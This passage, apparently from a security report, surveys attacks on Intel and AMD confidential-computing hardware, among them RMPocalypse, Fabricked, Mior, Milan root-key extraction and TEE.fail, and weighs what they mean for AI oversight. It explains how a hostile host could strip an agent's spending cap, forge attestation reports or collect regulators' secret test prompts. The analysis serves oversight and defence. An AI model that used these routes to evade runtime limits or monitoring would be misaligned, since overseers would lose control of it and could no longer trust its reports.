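The vendors' answer is much less convincing for confidential VMs that run AI. The main attraction of these VMs is that existing software runs in them unchanged, and TDXRay worked on unchanged software. A customer who follows Intel's advice has to find every component that handles private text, check whether its memory accesses reveal anything, and rewrite the components that leak. Few customers could do this for a whole operating system and the software that serves a language model. The hardware can also do more to prevent leaks than the vendors'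 answer implies. AMD's newer Zen 5 processors can hide encrypted memory from the hypervisor and restrict its view of performance counters, and AMD says these features address some of the leaks that the toolkit exposed.

The verifier's checks also depend on how a leak is fixed. The security version can reflect a microcode fix but not a fix in the application's code. When the fix is in the application, as with the software part of the ÆPIC Leak fix, the verifier has to find out from the developer whether the program still leaks.

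### What a leak does to oversight

Suppose a company runs an AI agent in a confidential VM, with code that blocks any payment above a set amount. If the host uses TDXRay to infer a user's prompts, the user loses privacy. But the host hasn't changed the code that blocks payments, so an attestation report describing that code is still true. The user could reasonably keep relying on the spending cap while refusing to send the agent anything confidential.

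With a stolen attestation key, the operator can remove the spending cap and forge a report that the approved code is still running in a TEE. The operator may not need to attack its own server, because a key from someone else's machine may also work, as SGAxe showed with its Twitter account.

Other secrets fall between these cases, and their importance depends on what they unlock:

| What leaks | Effect on a runtime limit | What restores trust |
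|---|---|---|
| A user's prompts or documents | The limit still holds | Nothing can make the data private again, but a repair protects later data |
| A payment password or the key to a connection | The operator may be able to go around the limit | A repair, then a new password or key |
| An attestation key | The operator can remove the limit and still appear to comply | A repair, new attestation keys, and refusal of the old ones |

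A spending cap on an agent works if the agent's VM holds the only password to the payment account, because every payment then has to pass through the approved code. A host that obtains the password through a leak like Skyfall can pay directly and bypass the cap, even though the code that enforces it is intact. Designers of runtime limits therefore have to protect the few secrets a limit depends on more carefully than the data that pass through it.

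Even a leak of prompts can weaken oversight if the overseer needs them to stay secret. A regulator might test a model with questions that the operator is not supposed to recognise. A host that can infer prompts could collect the questions and prepare the model for them.

In compute verification, the chips' owner already knows most of the data on them but not the attestation key, so a leak helps the owner mainly if it exposes that key. Of the attacks described here, only Foreshadow and SGAxe obtained an attestation key, both on an older generation of Intel's technology. Skyfall did not demonstrate extracting one, and AMD's chips sign their reports on a separate security processor. However, an SGX enclave signs TDX reports, so another leak like Foreshadow in a current Intel server chip could make TDX reports untrustworthy too.

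## Fabricked and Mior, where AMD protections were left unset at start-up

A leak like Skyfall lets a host read data that a TEE should hide. Between October 2025 and November 2026, researchers at ETH Zurich published three attacks, RMPocalypse, Fabricked and Mior, that go further by letting a host alter a confidential VM and misreport what it runs. All three interfere with the same step in the start-up of AMD's SEV-SNP, when the server fills in the table that records who owns each page of memory.

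### The table that protects every page

Encrypting a VM's memory does not stop the hypervisor from rearranging it. The hypervisor decides where in the server's physical memory each of the VM's pages goes, and in AMD's earlier designs it could move them at any time. *RMPocalypse* (Schlüter and Shinde, 2025) describes a VM with one function that checks a password and another that always returns the value the program treats as "correct". The hypervisor cannot read or rewrite either function, but it can make every login succeed by swapping the pages that hold them.

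SEV-SNP prevents this with the Reverse Map Table, which records whether a VM owns each page of physical memory and, if so, the address that VM uses for it. If the hypervisor swaps two pages, the record no longer matches and the processor blocks the access. The hypervisor still has to allocate memory to new VMs, so it can make a few harmless changes to the table through a special instruction. Any other change has to go through the security processor, which also produces attestation reports.

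Each entry takes 16 bytes, and on a large cloud server the whole table takes about 16 gigabytes. That is far too much to keep inside the processor, so AMD stores the table in ordinary memory, next to the data it protects. The table therefore also has to protect itself, which it does with entries that mark its own pages as closed to the hypervisor.

The table can protect itself only once it is complete. While the server is setting it up, no entries yet exist to keep the hypervisor out, a problem that Schlüter and Shinde call a "Catch-22". AMD assigns the setup to the security processor, which runs firmware that AMD writes and signs, and puts temporary barriers around the table until the setup is done. If a single wrong entry remains afterward, the hypervisor can use it to change the others for as long as the server runs.

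Attestation also depends on the table. The security processor keeps a page of management data for each VM, which includes the VM's measurement and a debug setting. When debugging is on, the host can read and write the VM's memory, so a careful verifier rejects any VM whose attestation report shows it on. The security processor encrypts this page, but Schlüter, Wech and Shinde (2026) observe in *FABRICKED* that only the table prevents the hypervisor from overwriting it.

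A host that controls the table can thus give a malicious VM the measurement of a harmless one, or turn on debugging after a customer has checked a VM. In both cases, a genuine chip signs the report, so the verifier's usual checks all pass.

### Three assumptions about one step

AMD's design assumed that the temporary barriers would keep the main processor cores from changing the table until set-up was over. *RMPocalypse* (2025) showed that the barriers, which worked at different points in the machine, did not fit together exactly and left a short opening. According to the two researchers' summary, a single eight-byte write was enough to compromise the entire table. They used it to forge measurements, turn on debugging, insert their own code into a VM and return a VM to an earlier state. MiTAC Computing, a server maker that passes on AMD's security notices, reports that AMD reproduced the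 problem and attributed it to a race condition, in which the result depends on which of two operations happens first.

Fabricked undermined the more basic assumption that whatever the security processor writes to memory arrives there. A modern AMD server processor is made of several smaller chips joined by an internal network called the Infinity Fabric, which carries data between the cores, the memory and attached devices. Part of this network is configured by the start-up firmware, which the host can replace. The security processor did not check that the configuration was locked, so malicious firmware could cause the security processor's writes to go elsewhere. The security processor then reported that set-up had succeeded, although the table in memory was still as the hypervisor had left it.

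The researchers' false measurement passed every time. In a separate test, they turned on debugging in VMs that had started with it off. This took an average of 1.59 milliseconds over 1,006 runs, and the VM could not detect failed attempts.

In Mior, the failed assumption concerned how start-up settings are checked. The team believes that the security processor reads back the values it has written to confirm that they are in place, which is a sensible precaution if the reply comes from memory. The team had a graphics card under its control reply instead, and start-up finished without errors. XCA's *Mior* (2026), the team's own summary, says the attack passed the initialization checks while critical protections stayed unset. XCA, short for interconnect corruption attacks, is the team's name for this family of flaws.

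The Hacker News reports that the debugging attack worked in all 1,000 attempts across both test runs. The researchers also started a VM with hostile code and overwrote its recorded measurement with one taken from a trustworthy VM. Its reports then showed the trustworthy value. Both attacks also worked when AMD's option for hiding encrypted memory from the hypervisor was turned on, because that option does not correct a table that is wrong from the start.

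The team says that Mior is a different flaw from Fabricked and is unrelated to AMD's fix for it. Mior also worked on firmware from before that fix, so the fix did not introduce the flaw.

### Who could carry out these attacks

The attacker in all three cases controls the hypervisor. Fabricked and Mior also require control of the start-up firmware, and Mior needs an attached device such as a graphics card, which an AI server is likely to have. None of the attacks requires opening the server or connecting anything to its memory. AMD's threat model covers a hostile host with these powers, so AMD accepted the flaws as in scope and repaired them. AMD's notice *SEV-SNP Physical Memory Aliasing* describes an attack that needs access to the motherboard. AMD planned no repair for that attack because it fell outside the threat model.

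Some motherboards make start-up firmware harder to replace by refusing to start with firmware that their maker has not signed. The researchers worked on a motherboard that accepts modified firmware. SEV-SNP does not check whether the motherboard has this safeguard, and an attestation report would not show that it was missing. Schlüter and colleagues add that cloud providers often have their own custom motherboards, so the provider would control the safeguard that is supposed to restrain it.

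Fabricked is harder for a cloud customer to carry out than for the provider, because providers restrict changes to firmware even when a customer rents a whole physical server. This is one reason the team did not try it on rented machines. A company that runs an AI agent on rented servers would probably need the provider's help to use Fabricked to get around its runtime limits. Compute verification, however, is meant to check the owners of AI data centres, who could carry out the attack without anyone's help.

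### Which processors the researchers tested

The researchers demonstrated RMPocalypse on all three generations of AMD server processors that support SEV-SNP: Zen 3, Zen 4 and Zen 5. They ran Fabricked and Mior on only one Zen 5 model, the EPYC 9135, because they had no Zen 3 or Zen 4 system on which they could change the firmware.

| Generation | RMPocalypse | Fabricked | Mior |
|---|---|---|---|
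| Zen 3 | Demonstrated | Untested, but AMD lists a repair | Untested, presumed affected |
| Zen 4 | Demonstrated | Untested, but AMD lists a repair | Untested, presumed affected |
| Zen 5 | Demonstrated | Demonstrated | Demonstrated |

In the summary of its notice on Fabricked, *SEV-SNP Routing Misconfiguration* (2026), AMD attributes the flaw to "some Zen 5-based products". But in the same notice, AMD also lists repairs for Zen 3 and Zen 4 servers and specifies which security versions verifiers should require on them. AMD may have added the repair to the older products as a precaution. Verifiers should follow the list, since anyone who read only the summary could keep accepting unrepaired older machines.

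### How AMD handled the flaws

AMD learned of RMPocalypse on 3 February 2025 and disclosed it on 13 October, a little over eight months later. The Hacker News (2025) reported that AMD had released fixes. Fabricked took almost exactly as long:

| Date | Event | Days from publication |
|---|---|---|
| 3 August 2025 | The researchers report Fabricked to AMD | 254 before |
| 14 August 2025 | AMD acknowledges the flaw | 243 before |
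| 26 November 2025 | AMD releases the repair for Zen 5 servers | 139 before |
| 2 December 2025 | Repair for Zen 3 servers | 133 before |
| 15 December 2025 | Repair for Zen 4 servers | 120 before |
| 14 April 2026 | AMD publishes the flaw and the security versions to require | 0 |

AMD had repairs ready for every affected line of EPYC server processors before Fabricked became public, and verifiers could refuse unrepaired servers on the day of disclosure. The certification gap was therefore zero, at least for verifiers who read the notice and raised their minimum. This is much better than Intel's record with ÆPIC Leak, when the gap was at least 112 days. Repairs for AMD's embedded processors took longer, and one line was still waiting for its repair in April.

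The repair for Mior was less complete when the flaw became public in the second week of November 2026. AMD lists new SEV firmware, which runs on the security processor, dated 12 August, but it planned to give server makers the accompanying platform firmware only in December. Even on that schedule, the details of the attack will have been public for more than two weeks before the makers receive the last part of the repair, and their customers will get it later still. A verifier who insisted on the complete repair in the meantime would have had to reject honest operators too.

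AMD's severity ratings are harder to defend than its dates. It scored Fabricked at 5.9 out of 10, counting serious harm to the integrity of a VM and none to its confidentiality, although the researchers had read the memory of a protected VM. RMPocalypse received 6.0, according to SecurityWeek's *RMPocalypse*. Microsoft's advisory on RMPocalypse, reposted by Net Services Group, stated that the flaw "does not expose plaintext data or secrets", but Schlüter and Shinde had shown that it does. Perhaps both companies were describing only the immediate effect, a corrupted table, and not what an attacker can do next. A company that installs updates in order of severity could easily leave the fixes for these flaws until last.

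Microsoft also pointed out that its Azure cloud has other safeguards to keep attackers from taking over a host. These help against an outsider who breaks into Azure, but they cannot reassure a customer who bought a confidential VM to avoid having to trust Microsoft.

### Who hears of a flaw first

Security researchers usually tell those who can install a fix about a flaw before they tell the public. Schlüter and colleagues say this is awkward for confidential computing, because cloud providers must be told before their customers, and the provider may be the attacker. The researchers told only AMD and left AMD to inform everyone else.

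The same difficulty is worse for AI oversight, because the operator under inspection needs the new firmware to repair its servers. The operator or its supplier will therefore usually have that firmware before the overseer knows why it matters. Engineers can sometimes work out what has changed by comparing the old and new firmware. With Fabricked, a dishonest operator of Zen 5 servers could have had 139 days to do this while verifiers still accepted unrepaired machines.

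A verifier can shorten this period by raising its minimum security version soon after AMD releases new firmware, without waiting to learn the reason for the release. But honest operators would then have to install every update quickly, including updates that turn out to be faulty or unimportant. An agreement on AI chips could set the deadline in advance, so that the parties wouldn't have to argue about it for each update.

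### What repeated failures in one step suggest

The three flaws in about thirteen months are more troubling because there were others. stack.watch's *Missing RMP Init Checks Allow Local Admin to Corrupt Guest Memory Integrity* (2026) records another flaw in the set-up of the same table, published on 10 February 2026. stack.watch's *AMD SEV Firmware Improper Init Corrupts RMP Memory* (2026) records one published the same day that could corrupt memory the table covers. An AMD bulletin (2026) from that month lists a way for a malicious hypervisor to bypass the table's protections.

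The ETH Zurich group has also broken SEV-SNP in other ways. In *BREAKFAST*, Giersfeld, Schlüter and Shinde (2026) make the security processor write values chosen by the attacker. XCA's *Staleus* (2026) describes an attack that leaves the security processor and the main cores with inconsistent views of memory.

There is a good case that AMD's protections are improving as flaws are found and fixed. AMD's first design left a VM's registers readable, its second encrypted them, and SEV-SNP then stopped the page-swapping attacks that had worked on both. Google reviewed AMD's security processor at an early stage, and *AMD Secure Processor for Confidential Computing* (Cohen, Forshaw and colleagues, 2022) already includes an attack on the page-ownership table. The flaws found since then have been subtler, and AMD has addressed the three main ones with firmware, without asking anyone to replace a processor.

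A high count of flaws may also reflect openness. Schlüter and colleagues considered Intel's processors too when they began the work that led to Fabricked, but gave up because Intel's equivalent checks are proprietary and undocumented. AMD had published documentation and some of the security processor's source code, although the source available for RMPocalypse was almost two years old and AMD had updated the firmware 19 times since. The same few people found all three flaws. Their success doesn't show that Intel's start-up process is safer, because outsiders have had so little chance to examine it.

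Still, the reply depends on each repair leaving fewer flaws to find, and XCA gives a reason to doubt this. It argues that AMD designed the Infinity Fabric for speed and flexibility when everyone trusted the start-up firmware and the hypervisor. With SEV-SNP, AMD declared both untrusted but left them able to configure parts of the network on which the security processor depends. The configuration spans dozens of interacting components, which XCA considers too many to test exhaustively or verify mathematically. The paper calls for a redesign of such networks "from the ground up".

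The history of the repairs gives some support to that conclusion, though researchers who specialise in attacking these networks might be expected to reach it. Schlüter and colleagues traced Fabricked to the missing check in the firmware and to the way the chip directs the security processor's memory traffic. They could not tell whether the chip's handling of that traffic was a hardware bug or intended, or whether correcting it would take a new generation of processors. AMD's notice describes only the missing check. Seven months later, Mior misdirected the security processor's traffic in another way.

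AMD could also make a corrupted table less damaging. All three attacks ended at the page of management data, which has no protection of its own against overwriting. Schlüter and colleagues credit Google's earlier security review with the idea of turning on debugging there, so the danger was already known. A separate integrity check on that page should have made it much harder to use the attacks on the table to forge measurements, though it would not have prevented the attacks themselves.

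The reply is mostly right for an ordinary cloud customer, whose provider is probably honest and installs updates, and SEV-SNP is safer after each repair. But an AI overseer has to consider what a dishonest host could have done before the repair. A Zen 5 server that reported an approved measurement in September 2025 could have been running something else, and nothing in its report would show this. If a regulator had been collecting such reports as a record of how a company used its chips, the later repair would not make the old reports more reliable.

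Runtime limits are easier to restore, because they mainly have to hold from the repair onward. The operator can install the repair, restart the agent with new passwords and produce a new attestation report showing a higher security version. The operator could also keep using the chip, because none of the three attacks extracted an attestation key from it.

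## The root key of AMD's first SEV-SNP servers

AMD could restore trust after RMPocalypse and Fabricked by issuing new firmware, because neither attack exposed a key. An attack published in May 2026 undermines this remedy on AMD's oldest SEV-SNP servers. In *Insecure Despite Proven Updated*, Shen and Qin (2026) used only software to extract the root key from a third-generation EPYC processor, code-named Milan. With that key they could forge an attestation report for any firmware version, including versions AMD has not released.

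### How AMD ties a key to a version

AMD fuses a different root key into each chip at the factory. When the server starts, the security processor first runs code that is built into the silicon and can't be changed. This code reads the root key and repeatedly applies a hash function to it, which turns any input into a random-looking output of fixed length. The output is easy to compute, but nobody knows a practical way to recover the input from it. The code applies the function more times for older firmware than for newer firmware. It gives the firmware only the final result, and the firmware's attestation key comes from that result.

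AMD's version numbers run from 0 to 255, but a simplified chain of four versions shows the principle:

| Who holds the value | Value held | Versions whose keys the holder can compute |
|---|---|---|
| Firmware version 1 | Root key hashed four times | 1 |
| Firmware version 2 | Root key hashed three times | 1 and 2 |
| Firmware version 3 | Root key hashed twice | 1, 2 and 3 |
| Firmware version 4 | Root key hashed once | 1, 2, 3 and 4 |
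| A thief with the root key | Root key itself | All, including future versions |

Suppose version 2 has a flaw that version 3 repairs. An operator who keeps version 2 and fully controls it can get the result of hashing the root key three times. Hashing that result once more gives the value for version 1, but getting the value for version 3 would require undoing a hash. A server can therefore pass for an older version, which is harmless, but not for a newer one with fixes it lacks. AMD deliberately lets an updated server produce reports for earlier versions.

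In the real design, the start-up loader, the SEV firmware and the microcode each have their own version number, and the attestation key depends on all three.

A verifier also needs evidence that the key belongs to a genuine chip. *AMD SEV-SNP* (2026), a primer on the technology, explains that AMD uses a closely guarded master key to certify an intermediate key for each processor family. The intermediate key certifies the attestation key of each chip at each version. A thief who computes an attestation key from the root key doesn't need to fake a certificate, because AMD has already certified that key.

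Cloud providers can sign reports with their own key instead, but this gives no extra protection because the provider's key reaches the chip through a channel that the versioned key protects. Shen and Qin treat the two keys as equally secure.

### Why AMD abandoned a single key

AMD's earlier SEV products had one attestation key per chip, which stayed the same whatever firmware the chip ran. Buhren, Werling and Seifert (2019), in *Insecure Until Proven Updated*, extracted this key from three EPYC processors and confirmed that AMD's certificates validated the signatures they made with it. An operator could roll the chip back to flawed firmware, extract the key, and sign reports claiming that the chip ran the latest version. No update could stop this, because the updated firmware used the same key. AMD introduced versioned keys with SEV-SNP to solve the problem.

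The versioned keys still come from a secret that never changes. Buhren, Jacob and colleagues (2021) made this point in *One Glitch to Rule Them All* after physically attacking AMD's first three generations of EPYC processors, including Milan, which was new that year. They extracted the secrets behind the attestation keys and concluded that remote attestation "must be considered broken" on all three generations. The attacker needed physical access to a processor that supported SEV, but not necessarily the victim's. Someone could buy one, extract its secret at home and use it to forge attestation reports for a machine elsewhere.

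AMD's threat model excludes physical attacks of this kind, so a customer could still believe that versioned keys would hold up against a host that used only software attacks.

### The Milan result

That November, AMD (2021) published a bulletin on more than twenty flaws in its server processors. One was in the way Milan decrypts firmware as it loads. AMD warned that an attacker with physical access or high privileges might run code on the security processor, "compromising the authenticity of the attestation state". It rated the flaw 6.9 out of 10 and credited Shawn Hoffman of Microsoft with reporting it. AMD gave no technical details, and nobody publicly exploited the flaw until Shen and Qin reconstructed it from the firmware more than four years later.

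AMD could not remove this loading flaw from chips it had already made, because the faulty code is part of the silicon. Milan also cannot block an old start-up loader, so anyone who controls the host can put the vulnerable firmware back, even on a fully updated server. AMD instead changed later firmware so that it did not depend on the faulty step, and raised the security version. An attacker could still take over the old firmware but would get only old keys, which a careful verifier would reject. AMD's bulletin dates the repaired firmware to 26 June 2021, although the company now says a slightly earlier release already had the fix.

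Shen and Qin agree that this was an effective way to contain the loading flaw, but they found a weakness in the hardware that protects the stored root key. Code running on the security processor under old firmware could exploit this weakness to recover the root key, and with it every versioned key. They demonstrated the whole attack on an EPYC 7413. They assumed an attacker who controls the hypervisor and can replace the start-up firmware, as AMD's threat model allows, but does not open the server.

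The root-key weakness went unreported from Milan's launch in 2021 until 8 April 2026. AMD publishes no documentation on how its chips protect the root key, so few outsiders could have found the weakness sooner.

The damage is narrower than with Foreshadow, because each root key belongs to a single chip and AMD's reports identify that chip. But a verifier is unlikely to learn which chip to refuse, because a forged signature looks the same as a genuine one and the theft happens on the owner's premises.

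The result also weakens the evidence that Milan servers have other fixes installed. For example, AMD lists a security version that Milan servers should report if they have the fix for Fabricked, but an operator with the root key could report that version without installing the fix.

### AMD's reply

The researchers had told AMD about their exploit of the loading flaw on 6 January 2026. AMD asked them to keep it confidential, first until February and then until 12 May, because it also affected some Threadripper PRO workstation processors, which lack versioned keys. The researchers reported the root-key weakness separately in April. On 29 April, AMD replied that an internal expert did not believe "any action is necessary on this ticket". AMD reasoned that the scenario was a chain of attacks, because an attacker would first have to use the loading flaw, which AMD had already disclosed.

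AMD took a similar view in public. *MilanLaunchy Firmware Loader* (2026), AMD's 12 May brief on the loading exploit, says the exploit is a "legacy attack" that the company mitigated in 2021 and that is not possible on modern firmware. The brief does not mention that the root key was extracted.

AMD is right that the attack depends on the loading flaw. Shen and Qin had to run code on the security processor before they could reach the root key, and the loading flaw gave them the only way to do so through software. A vendor can reasonably decline to treat every combination of known flaws as a new one. If AMD had closed the loading flaw completely, the root-key weakness would have no demonstrated use.

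But the loading flaw is still there. In 2021, AMD used versioned keys to limit what an attacker could gain from it, and the root-key weakness removes that limit. AMD's reply therefore relies on a repair that the new finding defeats. The exploit fails on modern firmware, but that does not stop a hostile operator, who chooses which firmware to install.

Shen and Qin make the more general point that AMD designed versioned keys for attackers who had already taken over old firmware. If old firmware could never be compromised, the single key of the earlier products would have been enough. AMD's own white paper emphasises that SEV-SNP protects against a return to older versions. Versioned keys therefore had to withstand an attack that begins with compromised old firmware, and on Milan they did not, so the researchers have much the stronger argument.

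It is less clear what AMD could have done for processors already in use. Shen and Qin mainly propose changes to future designs, such as stronger hardware protection for the stored root key. They also suggest deriving attestation keys from a fingerprint of the firmware, so that altered firmware would receive a different key even if it claimed a high version number. With keys derived this way, AMD could no longer produce reports for earlier versions or issue several releases under one number.

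Even without a technical fix, AMD could have warned verifiers that a Milan report no longer proves the firmware version if the host may be hostile. AMD's notices give verifiers who rely on them no reason to stop accepting such reports, and there is no sign that the certification gap will close.

An AI overseer could close the gap for itself by refusing all Milan servers, since the attestation report identifies the processor model. That would be fairly easy in a new agreement covering new machines, but in an existing one, honest owners would have to replace servers that otherwise work. The overseer could instead accept Milan servers only from operators it already trusts, as Secret Network came to do with its nodes, but this would hardly work for compute verification, where the chips' owner is the party under suspicion.

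### What is known about later processors

AMD's Zen 4 and Zen 5 server processors check firmware again after decrypting it, which blocks the loading flaw. Shen and Qin demonstrated the root-key weakness only on Milan.

| Generation | Loading flaw | Extraction of the root key by software |
|---|---|---|
| Zen 3 (Milan) | Present, with old firmware still installable | Demonstrated |
| Zen 4 | Not affected | Not demonstrated, and protection of the root key unknown |
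| Zen 5 | Not affected | Not demonstrated, and protection of the root key unknown |

Shen also reported a separate problem that might allow an attacker to run code on the security processors of all three generations. According to AMD's *SEV Firmware Arbitrary Code Execution* (2026), the attack requires physical access and is outside the threat model, but the company fixed the problem as an extra precaution. It released the main server updates in November and December 2025 and published the notice on 11 August 2026. The notice does not mention root keys, so it is not evidence that the later generations share Milan's weakness. The fix does show that AMD will sometimes defend against attacks it considers out of scope, which makes its refusal to act on the Milan result harder to understand.

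Verifiers thus have good reason to prefer Zen 4 and Zen 5 to Milan. But AMD has not shown them that the newer chips' root keys are safe, nor has it published enough for outsiders to show it themselves.

### EntrySign and the check on microcode

Versioned keys did help AMD recover from EntrySign, a flaw that Google researchers reported in September 2024. AMD's processors should accept only microcode that AMD has signed, but the researchers got them to accept microcode of their own. TechSpot, a technology news site, attributes the flaw to AMD's use of a message authentication function in the signature check, which needed a secure hash function.

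The attack required administrator privileges on the host, which a hostile operator has. A host that can replace the processor's microcode can undermine the protection of a confidential VM running on that processor. AMD rated the flaw 7.2 out of 10, considerably higher than Fabricked, with serious harm to both confidentiality and integrity.

AMD's first Zen processors, which went on sale in 2017, already had this error in a basic cryptographic check. It went undiscovered for about seven years, although SEV-SNP, which AMD built to resist hostile hosts, had been on the market for only about the last three. Early coverage listed Zen 1 to Zen 4 as affected, while Ubuntu's *EntrySign* (2026) also includes Zen 5.

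AMD fixed the flaw fairly quickly once it knew about it. TechPowerUp (2025) reports that AMD gave customers a confidential fix on 17 December 2024, 83 days after Google's report, and that the flaw became public on 3 February 2025. The full technical details remained secret for another 30 days so that organisations could install the fix and re-establish trust in their machines.

AMD issued new microcode for every affected platform, and some platforms also needed new SEV firmware so that attestation reports would show the change. As with the ÆPIC Leak repair, the owner has to install start-up firmware from the server's maker. A confidential VM can then confirm from its attestation report that the server has the fix, and verifiers could require this proof. On Milan, the proof can now be trusted only if the root key has stayed secret.

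### The signatures themselves

The attacks on AMD's attestation keys obtained the keys from the chips and did not break the signature scheme. AMD signs its reports with ECDSA, an elliptic-curve signature scheme that Intel's current quotes also use. Anyone can check an ECDSA signature with the signer's public key, but the scheme is secure only as long as nobody can work out the private key from the public one. Someone who could do that for the curve AMD uses could forge reports without access to a chip. Raising the required security version would not help, because the key for every version would have the same weakness.

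On 5 December 2026, Anthropic and OpenAI jointly announced that their researchers had found weaknesses in some of the cryptography that protects the internet (Anthropic, 2026). They did not name the algorithms, but said that the findings pose no immediate threat to the public and that the newer US post-quantum standards are unaffected. Stone (2026), in *AI Elliptic Curve Weakness*, relays a New York Times report of 7 December that the weakness involves elliptic curves, and that one source believes only a weaker version is exposed. Neither the companies nor the government has said which curves are affected, so the consequences for attestation are unknown.

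If the curves used for attestation turned out to be weak, the chipmakers would have to move to another signature scheme, because a new key of the same kind would have the same weakness. Verifiers would have to add support for the new scheme. Old reports would also become harder to use as evidence, because a forger could backdate a new one. A regulator who wants to rely on attestation reports for years should therefore keep an independent record of when each one arrived.

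## From BadRAM to DDRop, attacks by someone who can touch the server

Shen and Qin obtained AMD's root key without opening a server. Five other attacks, published between December 2024 and September 2026, exploit the server's memory modules, and four of them require someone to open the case and fit an interposer between the processor and its memory. Intel and AMD fixed BadRAM, the earliest of the five, but their threat models exclude interposers. A verifier therefore has to decide how far to trust a valid attestation report when the operator has physical access to the hardware.

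### What server chips gave up to protect more memory

SGX, Intel's enclave technology, originally protected memory better than Intel's and AMD's current server chips do. The processor kept a counter for each block of protected memory and increased it whenever the block changed. *SecScale* (2024), a proposed design for a server TEE, explains that the counter was part of the encryption, so each write effectively used a new key. Writing the same data twice therefore produced different encrypted text. The counters also gave the memory freshness, meaning the processor could tell a block's latest value from an older one.

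An attacker who could restore old data could also have restored the old counter, so SGX arranged the counters in a tree. Each level held counters for the level below, and the top level stayed inside the processor, out of the attacker's reach. To check one block, the processor might have to fetch several levels of the tree from memory, and the tree grew deeper as the protected memory grew.

Intel dropped the tree when it brought SGX to larger servers. *Supporting Intel® SGX on Multi-Package Platforms* (Johnson, Makaram and colleagues, 2025; first released by Intel in March 2021) explains that customers had begun to put whole applications into enclaves, which took far more memory than Intel had planned for. Another level of the tree would have multiplied the protected memory by eight, but it would also have taken up storage and slowed every program that used the memory heavily. Without the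 tree, protecting memory added only a small delay for encryption. The change raised the limit on protected memory from 512 megabytes to 1 terabyte, according to the poster *TEE.fail* (Chuang, Seto and colleagues, 2026).

The simpler encryption has two weaknesses. It uses no counter, so the same data written to the same address always produce the same encrypted text, and someone who watches the memory traffic for long enough can build a dictionary of encrypted values and their meanings. The processor also can't check whether a block is current. If a program records that an account is closed and an attacker then restores the block's earlier encrypted contents, the processor decrypts them as usual and the program reads the account as open.

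The stronger of TDX's two modes stores a short integrity code with each memory block to detect whether someone has altered or moved it. The code takes up space normally used for error correction, which makes the memory somewhat less reliable. Even this mode does not provide freshness, because an attacker can restore an old block together with its old code, and the two will still match.

Software can reduce the repetition in the ciphertext by mixing a new random value into sensitive data at every write. Intel warns that mixing in a random value only once just makes the attacker's dictionary larger, and that using a new one for every write takes extra storage.

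Johnson and colleagues at Intel acknowledged in 2021 that the server version of SGX had both weaknesses. The later attacks showed how cheaply people could exploit them.

Removing the tree also made aliases more dangerous. An alias is a second address for the same place in memory, and a host may be able to use it to bypass the checks on the first address. The tree would have detected any change made this way. Intel replaced that protection with a marker on each block and a search for aliases while the server starts. Johnson and colleagues wrote that "there is no hardware we can add" to detect aliases between two protected addresses while the machine is running.

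### BadRAM and a memory module that misstates its size

When a server starts, it reads a description of each memory module from a small chip on the module. BadRAM, which a European team made public in December 2024, falsified that description to make the module appear larger than it was. The processor then used addresses with no separate memory behind them, and these became aliases for protected data.

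The BadRAM team used equipment costing less than $10. According to ITPro's *Researchers claim an AMD security flaw could let hackers access encrypted data*, they could fake attestation reports and insert a back door into any VM protected by AMD's SEV, including SEV-SNP. heise online's *BadRAM* says the attack also affected Intel processors in principle, but gave an attacker more options against AMD's EPYC server chips. The method of describing memory modules is about 30 years old, and heise online says manufacturers often implement it carelessly.

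The access an attacker needed depended on the module. Some makers had left the description unlocked, so the host's software could change it without anyone opening the server. With other modules, someone had to handle the module briefly.

AMD published a bulletin on 9 December 2024 and rated the flaw medium severity. The server maker MiTAC Computing lists the start-up firmware versions that contain the fix. Intel also issued a software fix, according to KU Leuven, the Belgian university where several of the researchers work. The fixes check for aliases at start-up, so they depend on the memory behaving the same way afterwards.

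### Battering RAM and WireTap on older servers

In September 2025, two teams published interposer attacks on servers with DDR4 memory, the generation before the current DDR5. Battering RAM changed what the processor read and wrote, while WireTap only observed the memory traffic.

Battering RAM came from a team at KU Leuven and the universities of Birmingham and Durham, some of whom had worked on BadRAM. Their interposer cost less than $50 and behaved normally while the server started, so it passed the checks that Intel and AMD had added after BadRAM. It then redirected protected addresses to places the attacker controlled, allowing "corruption or replay of encrypted memory" (The Hacker News, 2025). The attacker also needed control of the host's software.

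Keysight (2025), a maker of electronic test equipment, reports that the team could read and change any enclave's memory under Intel's SGX. SGX was especially exposed because it encrypts all the enclaves on a machine with one key. On AMD's chips, the team falsified the attestation of SEV-SNP virtual machines, so a customer could have accepted a VM that the host had tampered with.

WireTap, from Georgia Tech and Purdue University, attacked only SGX. It recorded encrypted memory traffic with a setup that cost about $1,000 and used the repeated ciphertext to recover an attestation key. Reports signed with that key looked the same as those from a genuine enclave.

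The two attacks threaten different people. To read a particular customer's data with Battering RAM, a host has to put the interposer in the server that holds the data. A forger using WireTap can get the key from any suitable server, including one bought for the purpose, and doesn't need the interposer afterward. Guarding the customer's server therefore doesn't prevent forgery.

Intel said the attacks applied to its third-generation Xeon server processors with DDR4 memory. These processors support SGX but came out before TDX was available to ordinary customers. A company could still hope to solve the problem by moving to newer servers, whose DDR5 memory is faster and harder to observe.

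### TEE.fail and keys from fully updated machines

That hope ended about a month later, on 28 October 2025, when the group behind WireTap published TEE.fail, an attack that records the traffic of DDR5 memory with equipment costing less than $1,000. The researchers used old, second-hand instruments and built the interposer with hobbyists' tools. An attacker still needs control of the operating system as well as physical access to the server. Estimates of how long the attack takes range from three minutes, in an article that Schneier quotes, to about fifteen minutes, in *Physical integrity, attestation, and the state of permissionless TEEs*, a post on an Ethereum research forum.

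Intel lists its fourth- and fifth-generation Xeon processors and the Xeon 6 as affected. The attack on these chips targeted an Intel enclave that certifies a machine's attestation keys. Both SGX and TDX rely on this enclave, so one stolen key undermined both technologies. Chuang and colleagues took the key from a machine that Intel's attestation data listed as fully up to date and used it to certify attestation keys of their own. They could then use any computer to sign any report.

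The forum post describes how the researchers forged a TDX report with nonsensical measurements that still passed verification at Intel's highest trust level. A careful verifier would have rejected those measurements because they matched no approved program, but a forger can just as easily insert approved ones.

The result against AMD was narrower. The researchers tested Zen 5 servers with Ciphertext Hiding, a feature that stops the hypervisor from reading a VM's encrypted memory but does not hide the traffic from a device on the memory connection. They extracted signing keys from OpenSSL, a widely used cryptographic library, while it ran inside a confidential VM. These were the application's keys, not AMD's attestation key, so the test showed that an attacker could steal a customer's secrets, but not that the attacker could forge AMD's attestation reports.

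The OpenSSL code already avoided memory accesses that depend on the key, as Intel and AMD recommend to prevent side channels. That was not enough, because an interposer also exposes the encrypted values, and equal values look the same when encrypted.

### Forged reports in real deployments

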